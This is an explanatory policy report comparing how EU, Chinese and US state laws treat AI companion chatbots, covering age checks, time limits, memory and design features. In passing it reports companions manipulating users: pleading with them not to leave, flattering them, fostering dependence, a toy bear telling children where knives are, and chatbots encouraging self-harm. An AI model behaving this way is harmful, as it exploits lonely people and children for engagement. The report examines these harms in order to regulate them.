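A limit for minors works only if the provider knows who is a minor, so adults may have to prove their age. Several chatbot laws and bills would stop providers from relying on a user's stated age or date of birth, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). Providers could instead check government ID, analyse faces or consult bank records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, points out in *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) that age-verification companies have already suffered several breaches. One version of the GUARD Act, a federal bill, would have required repeated checks, which EFF says would force companies to keep the sensitive data or collect it again.

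An age signal from the device would reveal less. Under a California law that takes effect in 2027, a parent who sets up a child's phone can enter the child's age, and the phone will send apps only the user's age bracket. The signal won't show whether a parent entered the wrong age or a teenager is using her father's phone.

A time limit that applied to everyone would need no age check, but it would also restrict adults, for whom it is much harder to justify.

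### Ways to collect less

Regulators could reduce the intrusion in several ways, but each gives up some of the information that an exposure rule needs.

| Method | What it can verify | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Counting on the device | Minutes that apps were open on that device | Use on other devices, or who was holding this one |
| A meter that the user holds | Total use across apps and devices, if she records it | Anything she leaves out |
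| Short retention | That the provider has deleted old conversations, if an auditor checks | Patterns over weeks or months |
| Aggregate reports | How use is spread across a product's accounts | One person's total across accounts or companies |
| Tiers based on design features | What the product does in tests | How long or how privately people use it |

A phone could add up the minutes spent in all its companion apps and block them at the limit without reporting the total to anyone. This would work less well for a general-purpose assistant, because the phone could not tell homework from confiding without examining the conversation. Keeping data on a device protects it only if outsiders can't reach the device. DroneXL (2026) had praised DJI's Romo vacuum for storing its room maps locally rather than in the cloud, but local storage did not protect the maps once a stranger could connect to the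 vacuum through DJI's servers.

A user-held meter would resemble the dosimeter a radiation worker wears, except that the user would own the readings and could share them with a doctor or with researchers studying heavy use. The meter would suit adults who want to track their habits. It could not enforce a limit on someone determined to exceed it, because that person could switch the meter off.

Short retention limits the damage from a leak. A June 2026 draft of California's SB 1119 would have required providers to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours by default, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If a girl talked to her companion every night for a year, a leak would expose about two nights instead of 365. But a provider that deletes everything after two days can't count the weeks of repeated use that predict attachment. It could keep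 only a count of the days each child used the companion, but the draft also required deletion of any "interaction log", which might include that count. Deletion also destroys evidence. The lawsuit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine quotes his last exchange with ChatGPT, and without saved messages his family would have found it much harder to learn what the chatbot had told him.

Aggregate reports could place a whole product in a tier without identifying anyone, as long as they gave the spread of use as well as the average. An average of ten minutes a day across 1,000 account holders could mean that everyone talks for ten minutes, or that 20 people talk for more than eight hours and the rest never open the app. The reports would still miss some heavy users, because a teenager who spent 50 minutes on each of two accounts would appear as two people within a one-hour limit. Because the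 company compiles the figures, a regulator would need auditors to check them.

Tiers based on design features need no data about real users. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, researchers installed five companion apps on factory-reset phones, using accounts that nobody could trace to them. They followed a script from sign-up to cancelling a paid subscription, and reopened each app after 4 and 25 hours away. When they told Nomi's character they were leaving, it replied, "Wait, please don't go!" They recorded 276 "dark patterns" (designs that benefit the company at the user's expense) and 171 instances of humanlike presentation.

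A regulator could repeat such a test for every new version of an app. But the walk-throughs were too short to show how the apps behave after months of use, and a regulator who used only this method would be assigning tiers by design instead of exposure. Aggregate reports could partly address this by showing which products people use heavily enough to justify longer tests.

### The civil-liberties objection

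EFF's August 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee is mainly about records and identity checks rather than counting minutes. In it, EFF criticizes the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill that would require companies to offer parents a "full record of the conversations and activity" of their teenagers. EFF calls such a record a "valuable vault of extremely personal information" that would attract hackers, identity thieves and people pursuing lawsuits. It adds that families disagree about how much independence a teenager should have. The government doesn't require a 17-year-old to get parental permission to borrow a library book or search Google, and EFF sees no reason to require it when she asks an AI the same question.

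EFF also objects that age checks end anonymity, because a company could link every conversation to a verified identity. Millions of Americans lack current government ID or an account at a major bank, and EFF worries that the checks would shut them out. Some parents may also want their children to have access, and EFF gives the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child.

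Akalin and Giaretta raise a similar concern about robots in *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026), which discusses an EU proposal on child sexual abuse material. The Council has removed compulsory scanning from the proposal. As a warning rather than a prediction, they imagine Frank, a lonely old man who jokes to his care robot about skipping his pills and learns that it has told his healthcare provider. They also point out that any channel that lets an authority monitor a robot gives attackers another way to access it, a risk that extends beyond this proposal.

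The Bondu leak supports the worry about stored conversations. That worry applies much less to a counter that stays on the phone, since a thief would learn little from a count of minutes. EFF would prefer privacy law that protects users of all ages, along with targeted enforcement against companies that cause harm. Such a law could keep a teenager's conversations private, but it would not make anyone more likely to notice that she was in trouble.

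Privacy groups disagree about rules for minors. Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox* reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) supports the Youth AI Privacy Act, while EFF warns that separate rules for minors would lead companies to collect more data to find out which users are minors. In its comments on a Maryland bill, EPIC also called for companies to make chatbots "safer for everyone", which need not involve age checks.

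Design rules may still face a free-speech challenge. EFF notes that federal courts have largely blocked state laws on age-appropriate design because they probably violate the First Amendment. The California committee's staff think the government has more freedom to restrict what an AI produces on its own. They cite a Florida judge who rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence in a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's death. The parties settled that case, and no authoritative ruling has yet decided the question.

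## Where the EU AI Act and the proposals of 2026 place these systems

EU law sorts AI products mostly by intended use and design, which requires fewer records about users than a time limit would. The AI Act's compute threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The Act has four other sets of rules for finished products, which it calls AI systems. Three products show how these rules work: a companion app for adults, a humanoid that does chores and chats with the household, and a talking teddy bear.

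### The Act's four sets of rules

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | What they cover | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions (Article 5) | Harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerability and several other practices | 2 February 2025, with two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
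| Disclosure (Article 50) | Systems that interact directly with people, among others | 2 August 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses (Article 6(2) and Annex III) | Certain uses in eight areas, such as hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Article 6(1) and Annex I) | Some AI in products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2028 |

The provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce the system's risks, document how it works, keep logs and allow for human oversight. A company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting these duties until it significantly changes the design. A talking bear launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting them.

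### The companion app

William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High Risk AI Systems* lists the areas Annex III covers: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In most of these areas, an institution makes decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or give them a loan. Companionship is not on the list, and AI companions do not make such decisions.

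Two details could still make an app high-risk. One is emotion recognition, which Annex III lists under biometrics. The Act defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If a user types that he has been crying all evening and an app infers from those words that he is sad, the definition does not cover it, because the words are not biometric data. An app that infers sadness from his voice could be high-risk, even if it has much less information about him.

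The other is a medical purpose. If the provider sold the app as a treatment for depression, it would normally be a medical device that needs an independent inspection, and the Act would then treat it as high-risk.

The Act therefore usually imposes only disclosure duties for an ordinary text companion. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) confirms that the EU has no specific law for companions, though its data protection and platform laws may apply to them.

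Article 50 requires the provider to design the app so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The provider must inform them by the first interaction but does not have to repeat the notice. A man who has talked to his companion every night for two years may have seen one notice, on the first night. The provider also does not have to tell him that the companion has no feelings, although nearly a quarter of the British teenagers in McStay's survey believed that AI can feel.

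### What a ban on manipulation would require

Article 5 applies to every AI system, with one possible exception for machinery. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. To ban a companion for manipulation, a regulator would have to establish four things:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
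- these aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- people therefore make decisions that they would not otherwise have made;
- this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose an app answers every goodbye from a recently divorced man with a plea to stay. Over a year he stops seeing his friends and becomes depressed. A regulator could easily document the plea. To show that it changes behaviour, the regulator could compare users who receive it with users who don't, but the company holds that data. Harm is even harder to prove, because the divorce could explain both his depression and his long evenings with the app. The company could also cite the UK trial of relationship-seeking models, which found more attachment but no damage to psychosocial health after four weeks.

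*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which a Sciences Po law clinic produced with BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues that companion apps break Article 5. It says that "purposefully" refers to the product's intended use, so a regulator need not prove what the developer had in mind. But it concedes that the law is unclear about which techniques count as manipulative, and it objects that the threshold of significant harm often excludes psychological harm.

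That complaint seems too strong, because one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that introduce its articles, mentions psychological health and harms that accumulate over time. The law therefore leaves room to address gradual emotional harm, and the greater difficulty is proving it. The Commission's guidelines do not make a case against companions easier. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the guidelines list companions designed to increase engagement without manipulating users among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm.

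The ban on exploiting vulnerability doesn't require a manipulative technique. But as DLA Piper (2025) explains, the vulnerability must result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and the regulator must still show distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. A 15-year-old could qualify because of her age. The divorced man probably could not, since BEUC concludes that the ban doesn't cover loneliness and grief, even though companion apps appeal strongly to lonely and grieving people.

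The clearest violations of Article 5 are things a chatbot might do in a single conversation. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of chatbots that promote self-harm. Dependence that builds up over hundreds of friendly conversations is much harder to fit under the article.

The Omnibus added two bans that are easier to enforce, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break them without intending such output if the design foreseeably and reproducibly leads to it and the safeguards are inadequate. A regulator can check this by testing the product and doesn't have to prove that a particular user was harmed. The ban on intimate images would apply to a companion app that made realistic nudes of a user's former girlfriend without her consent,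 but not to one that made them of an invented character. Lawmakers could use the same kind of test for features that encourage dependence if they could specify those features.

### The home humanoid

Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the laws in Annex I and requires a conformity assessment by an outside body. That body checks the product against safety law before sale.

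A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a vision system that detects a person in a robot's work area and stops the robot. A humanoid carrying a pan of hot water needs a similar system to watch for children. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for certain safety components based on machine learning, so that system could be high-risk.

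But the Omnibus changed what that label means for machinery by moving it from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk duties apply in full to products in Section A, with some room to avoid duplicating other laws. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in Section B, and the duties have to come from the law on that type of product. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Act starts to classify AI in products as high-risk on the same date, so the new duties should apply to the vision system as soon as it gets the label.

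However, the amended wording may leave a gap elsewhere. Under it, "only" the listed provisions apply to such systems, and the list omits Article 5's ban on manipulation and Article 50's duty to disclose. If one AI system both steered the humanoid around the grandchildren and chatted with them, its maker could argue that neither rule applied to it. A court might reject that reading, since it would let a robot manipulate people in ways the Act forbids for an app. The problem would not arise if separate AI systems handled movement and conversation.

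The humanoid might not count as machinery, because the Machinery Regulation exempts some household appliances that come under electrical or radio equipment law. The Commission's draft notes that manufacturers can assess the safety of radio equipment themselves, so a humanoid regulated only as a radio device would probably not meet the second condition for being high-risk. An identical robot in a warehouse could not use the household exemption. A robot that stays by a frail man's bed at night could therefore face lighter duties than the same model working among trained adults, which is the reverse of what an exposure rule would require.

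### The talking teddy bear

Toys remain in Section A, so the bear could face the strictest rules of the three products if its chatbot is a safety component. Under the Commission's draft, software that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component, because nobody is in danger if it fails. A chatbot that talks freely to a five-year-old is different because a wrong answer could put the child in danger. The bear Kumma, for example, told testers where to find knives and matches.

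The Commission's draft also counts psychological harm, for example trauma severe enough to make everyday life much harder for someone. It treats loss of availability as a kind of failure. In principle, that could include a shutdown like Moxie's, though a few days of crying would probably not amount to trauma.

The second condition is the outside assessment. Some toy makers can follow official standards and certify their own toys instead, but under the new toy safety regulation, doing so does not change the classification or free them from the high-risk duties. That regulation applies only from August 2030, so classification will depend on the older toy directive for the first two years that the Act's rules on products apply.

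This route's main weakness for emotional harm is that, unless the chatbot is also meant to prevent harm, it counts as a safety component only if its failure could endanger the child. If the bear remembers her secrets, comforts her every night and becomes more important to her than her friends, it has done what its maker intended, so it has not failed.

### Criteria for adding new uses

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law if they pose at least as much risk as those already listed. Article 7(2), which the Omnibus left unchanged, gives 11 criteria for judging that risk.

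| Criterion | Applied to a companion app | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Intended purpose | Friendship or romance, as the provider describes it | Stated use |
| (b) Extent of actual or likely use | Number of users, and perhaps their hours | Exposure |
| (c) Nature and amount of data, especially sensitive data | Confidences about health, sex or family | Emotional intimacy, indirectly |
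| (d) Autonomy, and whether a human can override the system | Nobody but the user sees most replies | Privacy of use, indirectly |
| (e) Harm already caused, or significant concerns about it | Lawsuits and reported suicides | Past harm |
| (f) Potential extent of harm, including its intensity and effect on particular groups | From lost sleep to suicide, with minors perhaps worst affected | Severity and vulnerability |
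| (g) Dependence on the outcome, especially if people cannot opt out | Users can delete the app but may feel unable to | Exposure, in part |
| (h) Imbalance of power, or a vulnerable position | The company controls the companion, and some users are children | Vulnerability |
| (i) How easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed | Nobody can cancel an attachment | Severity |
| (j) Likely benefits | Comfort for lonely people | Benefit |
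| (k) Protection under other EU laws | Data protection and consumer law | Existing safeguards |

Criterion (b) comes closest to exposure in the toxicological sense, but the Act doesn't specify whether "extent" means the number of users or how much each one uses the system.

"Dependent" in criterion (g) can also mislead, because it refers to people who need a result from the system and cannot reasonably avoid it, such as a family whose benefits depend on an algorithm's decision. A companion's user can, in principle, leave at any time. Emotional dependence makes the user want to stay, which the criterion doesn't mention. Criterion (h) fits companions better, because a company that can change someone's confidant overnight has considerable power over that person.

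The criteria do not mention how many hours or months one person spends with a system, how physically close it comes, or whether anyone else is present. The Commission could consider these under (b), (d) or (f), but nothing requires it to. The criteria also have no weights, so two officials could reach opposite conclusions about the app from the same facts.

Article 7(1) of the AI Act lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III only within the eight existing areas, so a companion app could score badly on every risk criterion and still stay off the list. The Commission could perhaps add a companion that reads emotions from faces, as a form of biometrics, but a text companion belongs to none of the eight areas. To make companions high-risk as a class, as *Playing Games with My Heart* recommends, Parliament and the Council would probably have to create a ninth area. Article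 112 requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether Annex III needs new areas.

BEUC proposes stricter duties for more immersive companions, which would partly tier regulation by exposure. It also wants the Act to recognise dependence and emotional manipulation as harms, even without physical injury.

### The KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access in Article 14. Its best-known measure would prevent children under 15 from opening accounts on certain social media and video platforms by themselves (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, 2026). Neither Parliament nor the Council has adopted the proposal.

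Article 14 would require providers to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations unless safety required it. Providers would have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards. Social networks, video platforms and games could not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

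Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. The proposal also covers general chatbots, so a company could not avoid it by calling its companion an assistant, as it could under definitions based on marketing. The duties would depend on a design feature and on whether minors can access the chatbot, not on how long they use it.

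Roeingh mainly criticizes the proposal for not making clear where attachment ends and dependence begins. He imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises to always be there. No single message looks harmful, but over months she might come to rely on the companion instead of on people. The same design could also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A chatbot can also feel like a friend without calling itself one, since ordinary training can make it warm and agreeable. Article 14 doesn't expressly address training.

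The word "likely" means that a provider must predict dependence before release. Developers can already measure how strongly a model invites a relationship, as the UK trial did with its steering scale, but dependence takes weeks of use to appear. The main trials of companion use included no minors, and a company that gave children a companion to test for dependence would risk causing the harm the law is meant to prevent. A provider could more easily comply with a list of forbidden behaviours, such as pleading with a child not to leave or telling her that nobody else understands her. It would be narrower than the current wording, though, and companies could design around it.

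Monitoring after release could catch what early tests miss, but the proposal exempts micro and small companies from it. In EU law, a small company generally has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A companion app built on someone else's model may not need more staff than that, however many teenagers use it. The exemption is based on company size, as a compute threshold is based on model size, so it could free the maker of an intensely used app from the duty most likely to reveal harm.

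The evidence for the memory rule is also limited. Remembered history may well make a companion feel more like a friend, but in the UK trial memory had almost no effect on adults over four weeks. Forgetting also carries risks. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and talks to the chatbot again the next day. The safety exception would let the chatbot remember the first conversation, but only if it recognised that the conversation mattered. Peart's tests suggest that models are worse at this when signs of distress are scattered.

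### The Digital Fairness Act

Adults would get more protection from the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Act would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation and add nearly twenty digital obligations. The proposal follows a 2024 review which found that consumer law was becoming less effective against practices such as addictive design and manipulative interfaces. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

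Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would cover every business with an online interface, including companion apps that aren't social platforms. The law would also blacklist certain designs outright, and the Commission could add to the blacklist later. If researchers showed that a companion app's pleas to stay manipulate users, the Commission might be able to ban such pleas without a new law. It could not add companionship to Annex III of the AI Act in the same way.

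The proposal also has a broader test of vulnerability, which covers age, disability and any "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. A recent divorce or bereavement might qualify, which would help the man whom Article 5 of the AI Act probably leaves out. Another provision would stop companies from using sensitive personal data to target adverts by profiling, so an app could not choose adverts based on what he confided about his depression. For widespread violations, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

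This is still consumer law, which suits some harms from companions better than others. If a plea to stay led the man to renew a subscription he had meant to cancel, it would clearly have affected his economic behaviour. A regulator would have a harder case if the plea only made him lose sleep and miss an evening with friends.

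## Companion chatbot laws that limit hours, memory and features

The EU has only proposed rules specific to AI companions, but China, California and New York have enacted theirs. Some of these laws include rules based on hours of use, which brings them closer to regulating by exposure than anything in the AI Act. Most of the duties they impose still depend on the chatbot's design and the user's age.

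### China's Interim Measures

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that sustain an emotional interaction with the user, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). Customer service bots, question-and-answer tools, work assistants and research tools are exempt if they don't involve sustained emotional interaction. The meaning of "sustained" is unclear, and the measures leave much of that judgment to providers.

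The measures prohibit providers from catering to users of any age so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or damage real relationships. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a parent's consent to offer any other humanlike service to a child under 14. They must also build a mode for minors with time limits and alerts to guardians.

A service must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It must also display a prominent warning if the provider detects overdependence. Both rules apply to users of all ages, but neither requires the service to end the conversation.

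The measures also require a safety assessment when a provider launches a service, adds features, makes a major technical change or faces a risk to national security or the public interest. An assessment is also required when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The provider sends the report to provincial regulators, and app stores must check that it has done so before they list the app.

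The assessment must cover how many people use the service, how long they use it and how old they are. Chinese regulators will therefore receive much of the data that an exposure tier would need, although hours of use don't trigger an assessment. A service with 5,000 users who talk to it all evening falls below the threshold, even though one that 100,000 people open for a minute each month reaches it. Just Security points out that emotional dependence is not a separate category in the assessment, even though preventing it is one of the measures' main aims.

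### What happened to users in China

The largest platforms reacted by removing features. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its user-built personas on 30 June. Doubao and Qwen, the country's two biggest consumer AI apps, did the same around 15 July, with about ten days' notice. Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, though only some of those users had personas. All three companies kept their general-purpose assistants running.

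On the social platform Rednote, some users mourned personas they had modelled on dead relatives or partners and trained over several years. Others were angry about losing a companion they had come to see as a lover after two years of daily conversation. Some parents of small children were relieved. These individual reactions don't show how common distress was or how long it lasted, but they suggest that a rule against emotional dependence can hurt people who are already dependent, at least when companies comply by switching the companion off. A longer notice period or a way to export the persona might have reduced that harm.

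It is also unclear whether the closures reduced people's exposure. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its app built around persona chat. People who had kept one persona alongside an ordinary assistant were therefore sent to an app that offered little besides personas. Chinese media reported that Maoxiang had its own anti-addiction system, but its privacy policy of 15 July said only that the platform "may" verify ages. Minor mode was off by default, and a *Beijing Daily* investigation found that turning it on left four personas, all of them teachers or homework helpers.

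Smaller companion apps also kept running. Just Security warns that users may move to them, which would leave regulators looking for harm after it has happened. Nobody yet knows how many users have moved.

### California's first law

California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot by function, as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) lists the law's exemptions, which cover bots used only for customer service or business purposes and, with conditions, video game characters and voice-controlled speakers. A talking teddy bear that remembers what a child tells it seems to fit the definition better than the exemption for speakers.

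If an operator knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content for these users. For users of all ages, they must maintain a protocol for suicide and self-harm.

In 2025, legislators passed both SB 243 and AB 1064, which would have used a form of capability test. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless it was not foreseeably capable of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or sexual interactions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it might amount to a total ban for minors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). His worry was reasonable, because a language model can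 produce almost any kind of text if a user pushes hard enough, so few developers could have promised that their chatbot was incapable of a harmful reply.

### Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119, a successor to SB 243, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose mother, Maria Raine, told a Senate hearing that he had started using ChatGPT in September 2024 for geometry and Spanish grammar, and that within a few months it had become his closest companion (CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026)). The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. A chatbot can meet that definition without being designed for companionship (Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026)), so the law probably covers some general-purpose assistants.

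From 1 July 2027, Adam's Law requires four default settings for users under 18:

- no more than one hour in a single continuous session;
- no more than two hours a day with all of the operator's companion chatbots together;
- no persistent memory of earlier conversations;
- no push notifications.

Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay fixed if no parent's account is linked to the child's. An operator must either determine its users' ages or apply the protections to everyone. An operator that excludes children must check ages and publish how it does so, but it avoids nearly all the other duties. Character.AI announced a ban on under-18s before the law passed.

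The law doesn't define a continuous session, so a child might be able to use both hours in one evening by closing the app for a minute in between. Medical device law prevents this kind of evasion by ignoring temporary interruptions. The daily limit is harder to evade, but it applies to each operator separately, so a teenager with companions from three companies could talk for six hours a day without exceeding it.

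The memory rule is less strict for users aged 16 and 17. An operator may store their old conversations for them to reopen, as long as it doesn't use the conversations to build a lasting profile. On one reading of a complicated clause, it may also turn on persistent memory by default if it has effective controls to stop its safety measures from degrading. The law lists limits on multi-turn conversations as one example of such controls. This condition is sensible because chatbots have a known weakness, which is that their safeguards can fail as a conversation gets longer.

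The final law dropped the draft rule on deleting children's conversations within 48 hours. An operator must keep the relevant records for at least three years if it has notified a parent of an imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, or if it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. Keeping these records makes a leak more damaging but gives families evidence.

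Operators must also take reasonable measures, from the start of the first conversation, to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards children. These include discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on the companion for emotional support, and suggesting that the child hide their use.

The law seems to leave a gap in California's chatbot rules. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, it repeals SB 243's protections for known minors, including the three-hour reminder, but its new defaults do not start until six months later. The suicide protocol will continue during the gap.

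An operator's size affects only the independent audits, which begin in 2029. Operators with less than $500 million in annual gross revenue are exempt until 2032. An app with two million teenage users whose operator earns less than that would be exempt until then, but in China its number of users would trigger a safety assessment.

### New York's two laws

New York's first companion law, from 2025, resembles SB 243. It requires operators to detect suicidal ideation, refer users to crisis services and tell users they are talking to a computer. Operators must repeat this reminder every three hours in a continuing interaction, for adults as well as minors.

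The second law mainly restricts features. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). A companion may not suggest to a child that it is a real person, flatter the child or encourage secrecy. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, a companion also may not present statements as its own opinions, or imply that it holds a position of authority or has a personal or professional relationship with the user.

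Some of these categories could cover useful products. Suppose an AI reading tutor tells a seven-year-old, "I'm your reading teacher, and I think you did brilliantly today." It has arguably claimed a professional relationship, expressed an opinion and flattered her. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which makes it hard to tell where ordinary responsiveness ends. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier, broader draft covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface, including coding assistants.

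Providers must offer several ways to check age, including at least one that doesn't rely on government ID, and delete the age data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000, and the law sets up a public website for complaints (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026). A court could also order a company to shut down the chatbot or destroy data.

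### Other states and the UK

Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 also take effect on 1 January 2027. Just Security describes them as focused on acute harms such as suicide and sexual exploitation, with extra rules against manipulating minors. An example of such manipulation is a message in which the chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it. Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, whether or not the chatbot is capable of a relationship.

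There is no federal equivalent. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, but nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action. States have also used older consumer protection laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under those laws, alleging that it hurt children and deceived adults.

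The UK government's planned ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s depends on the chatbot's role. A character that presents itself to a 15-year-old as her best friend might fall outside the ban, but it would probably break New York's rule against implying a personal relationship.

### The laws compared

| | China | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law | New York, both laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
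| Definition | Imitates a person and sustains emotional interaction | Can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Same as SB 243 | AI companions that give ongoing, adaptive responses |
| Age | All ages, with stricter rules for minors | Some duties for all, others for known minors | Under 18, or everyone if the operator doesn't determine age | Reminders for all, feature bans for under-18s |
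| Time | Reminder after two hours, plus limits in minor mode | Reminder every three hours for known minors | One hour a session and two hours a day by default | Reminder every three hours |
| Memory | No general ban | No limit | Off by default, with exceptions at 16 and 17 | Limits on some features that use personal information |
| Scale | Assessment at one million registered or 100,000 monthly users | None | Audit exemption below $500 million revenue until 2032 | None |
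| Main exemptions | Customer service, work and research tools without sustained emotional interaction | Customer service and business bots, some game characters and speakers | As SB 243, plus some college and workplace chatbots | Adults, for the feature bans |

None of these laws uses training compute as a criterion. The same duties apply to a companion that runs on a small open-weight model and one that runs on a frontier model if both offer the same features to the same users. The only measures of size in these laws are the business's number of users and its revenue.

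The time rules would barely affect the teenager who talks to her companion for an hour every night. An hour is too short to trigger the Chinese reminder or the three-hour reminders, and it fits within both of California's limits. The memory and feature rules would change much more. If she were 15, the app could no longer bring up what she confided last week by default, and at any age under 18 it could not claim to understand her as nobody else does.

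Adults in California would still be covered by the suicide protocol and would get a notice if they could mistake the chatbot for a human, but they would have no limits on hours, memory or simulated romance. China's ban on inducing dependence would protect adults too. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, asked California's legislators to extend the bill to vulnerable users of all ages, but they did not.

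### Where the hours came from

California's time limits don't appear to come from a dose-response curve. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) mentions time limits without justifying them, as do the analyses by the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Assembly committee. *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a nearly identical bill, lists the same one-hour and two-hour limits. Both bills built on a ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed and then halted, but the analyses don't trace the limits to it.

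The committees did cite evidence that chatbots can harm people: lawsuits over suicides, psychiatrists' reports of delusions after prolonged use, and an experiment in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. The experiment is a good reason to restrict flattery, but it can't justify a one-hour limit, because the effect appeared after one conversation.

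The office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, came closest to giving a basis for the limits. Alongside the limits, its press release cited a figure of 93 minutes a day for the average user's time with AI chatbots, 18 minutes more than on TikTok. That figure measures use rather than harm, and an average user would stay under the two-hour daily limit and could satisfy the one-hour limit by taking a break.

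Experiments don't support these particular numbers either. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, differences in attachment appeared among adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes each weekday. Twenty such sessions come to

20 × 5 = 100 minutes at least, and 20 × 10 = 200 minutes at most.

Adam's Law would let a child spend that much time with a companion in two days. A limit meant to prevent attachment would therefore have to be far lower, and even then it might not work. But the trial doesn't show that two hours is too high, because it included no children and attachment isn't necessarily harmful.

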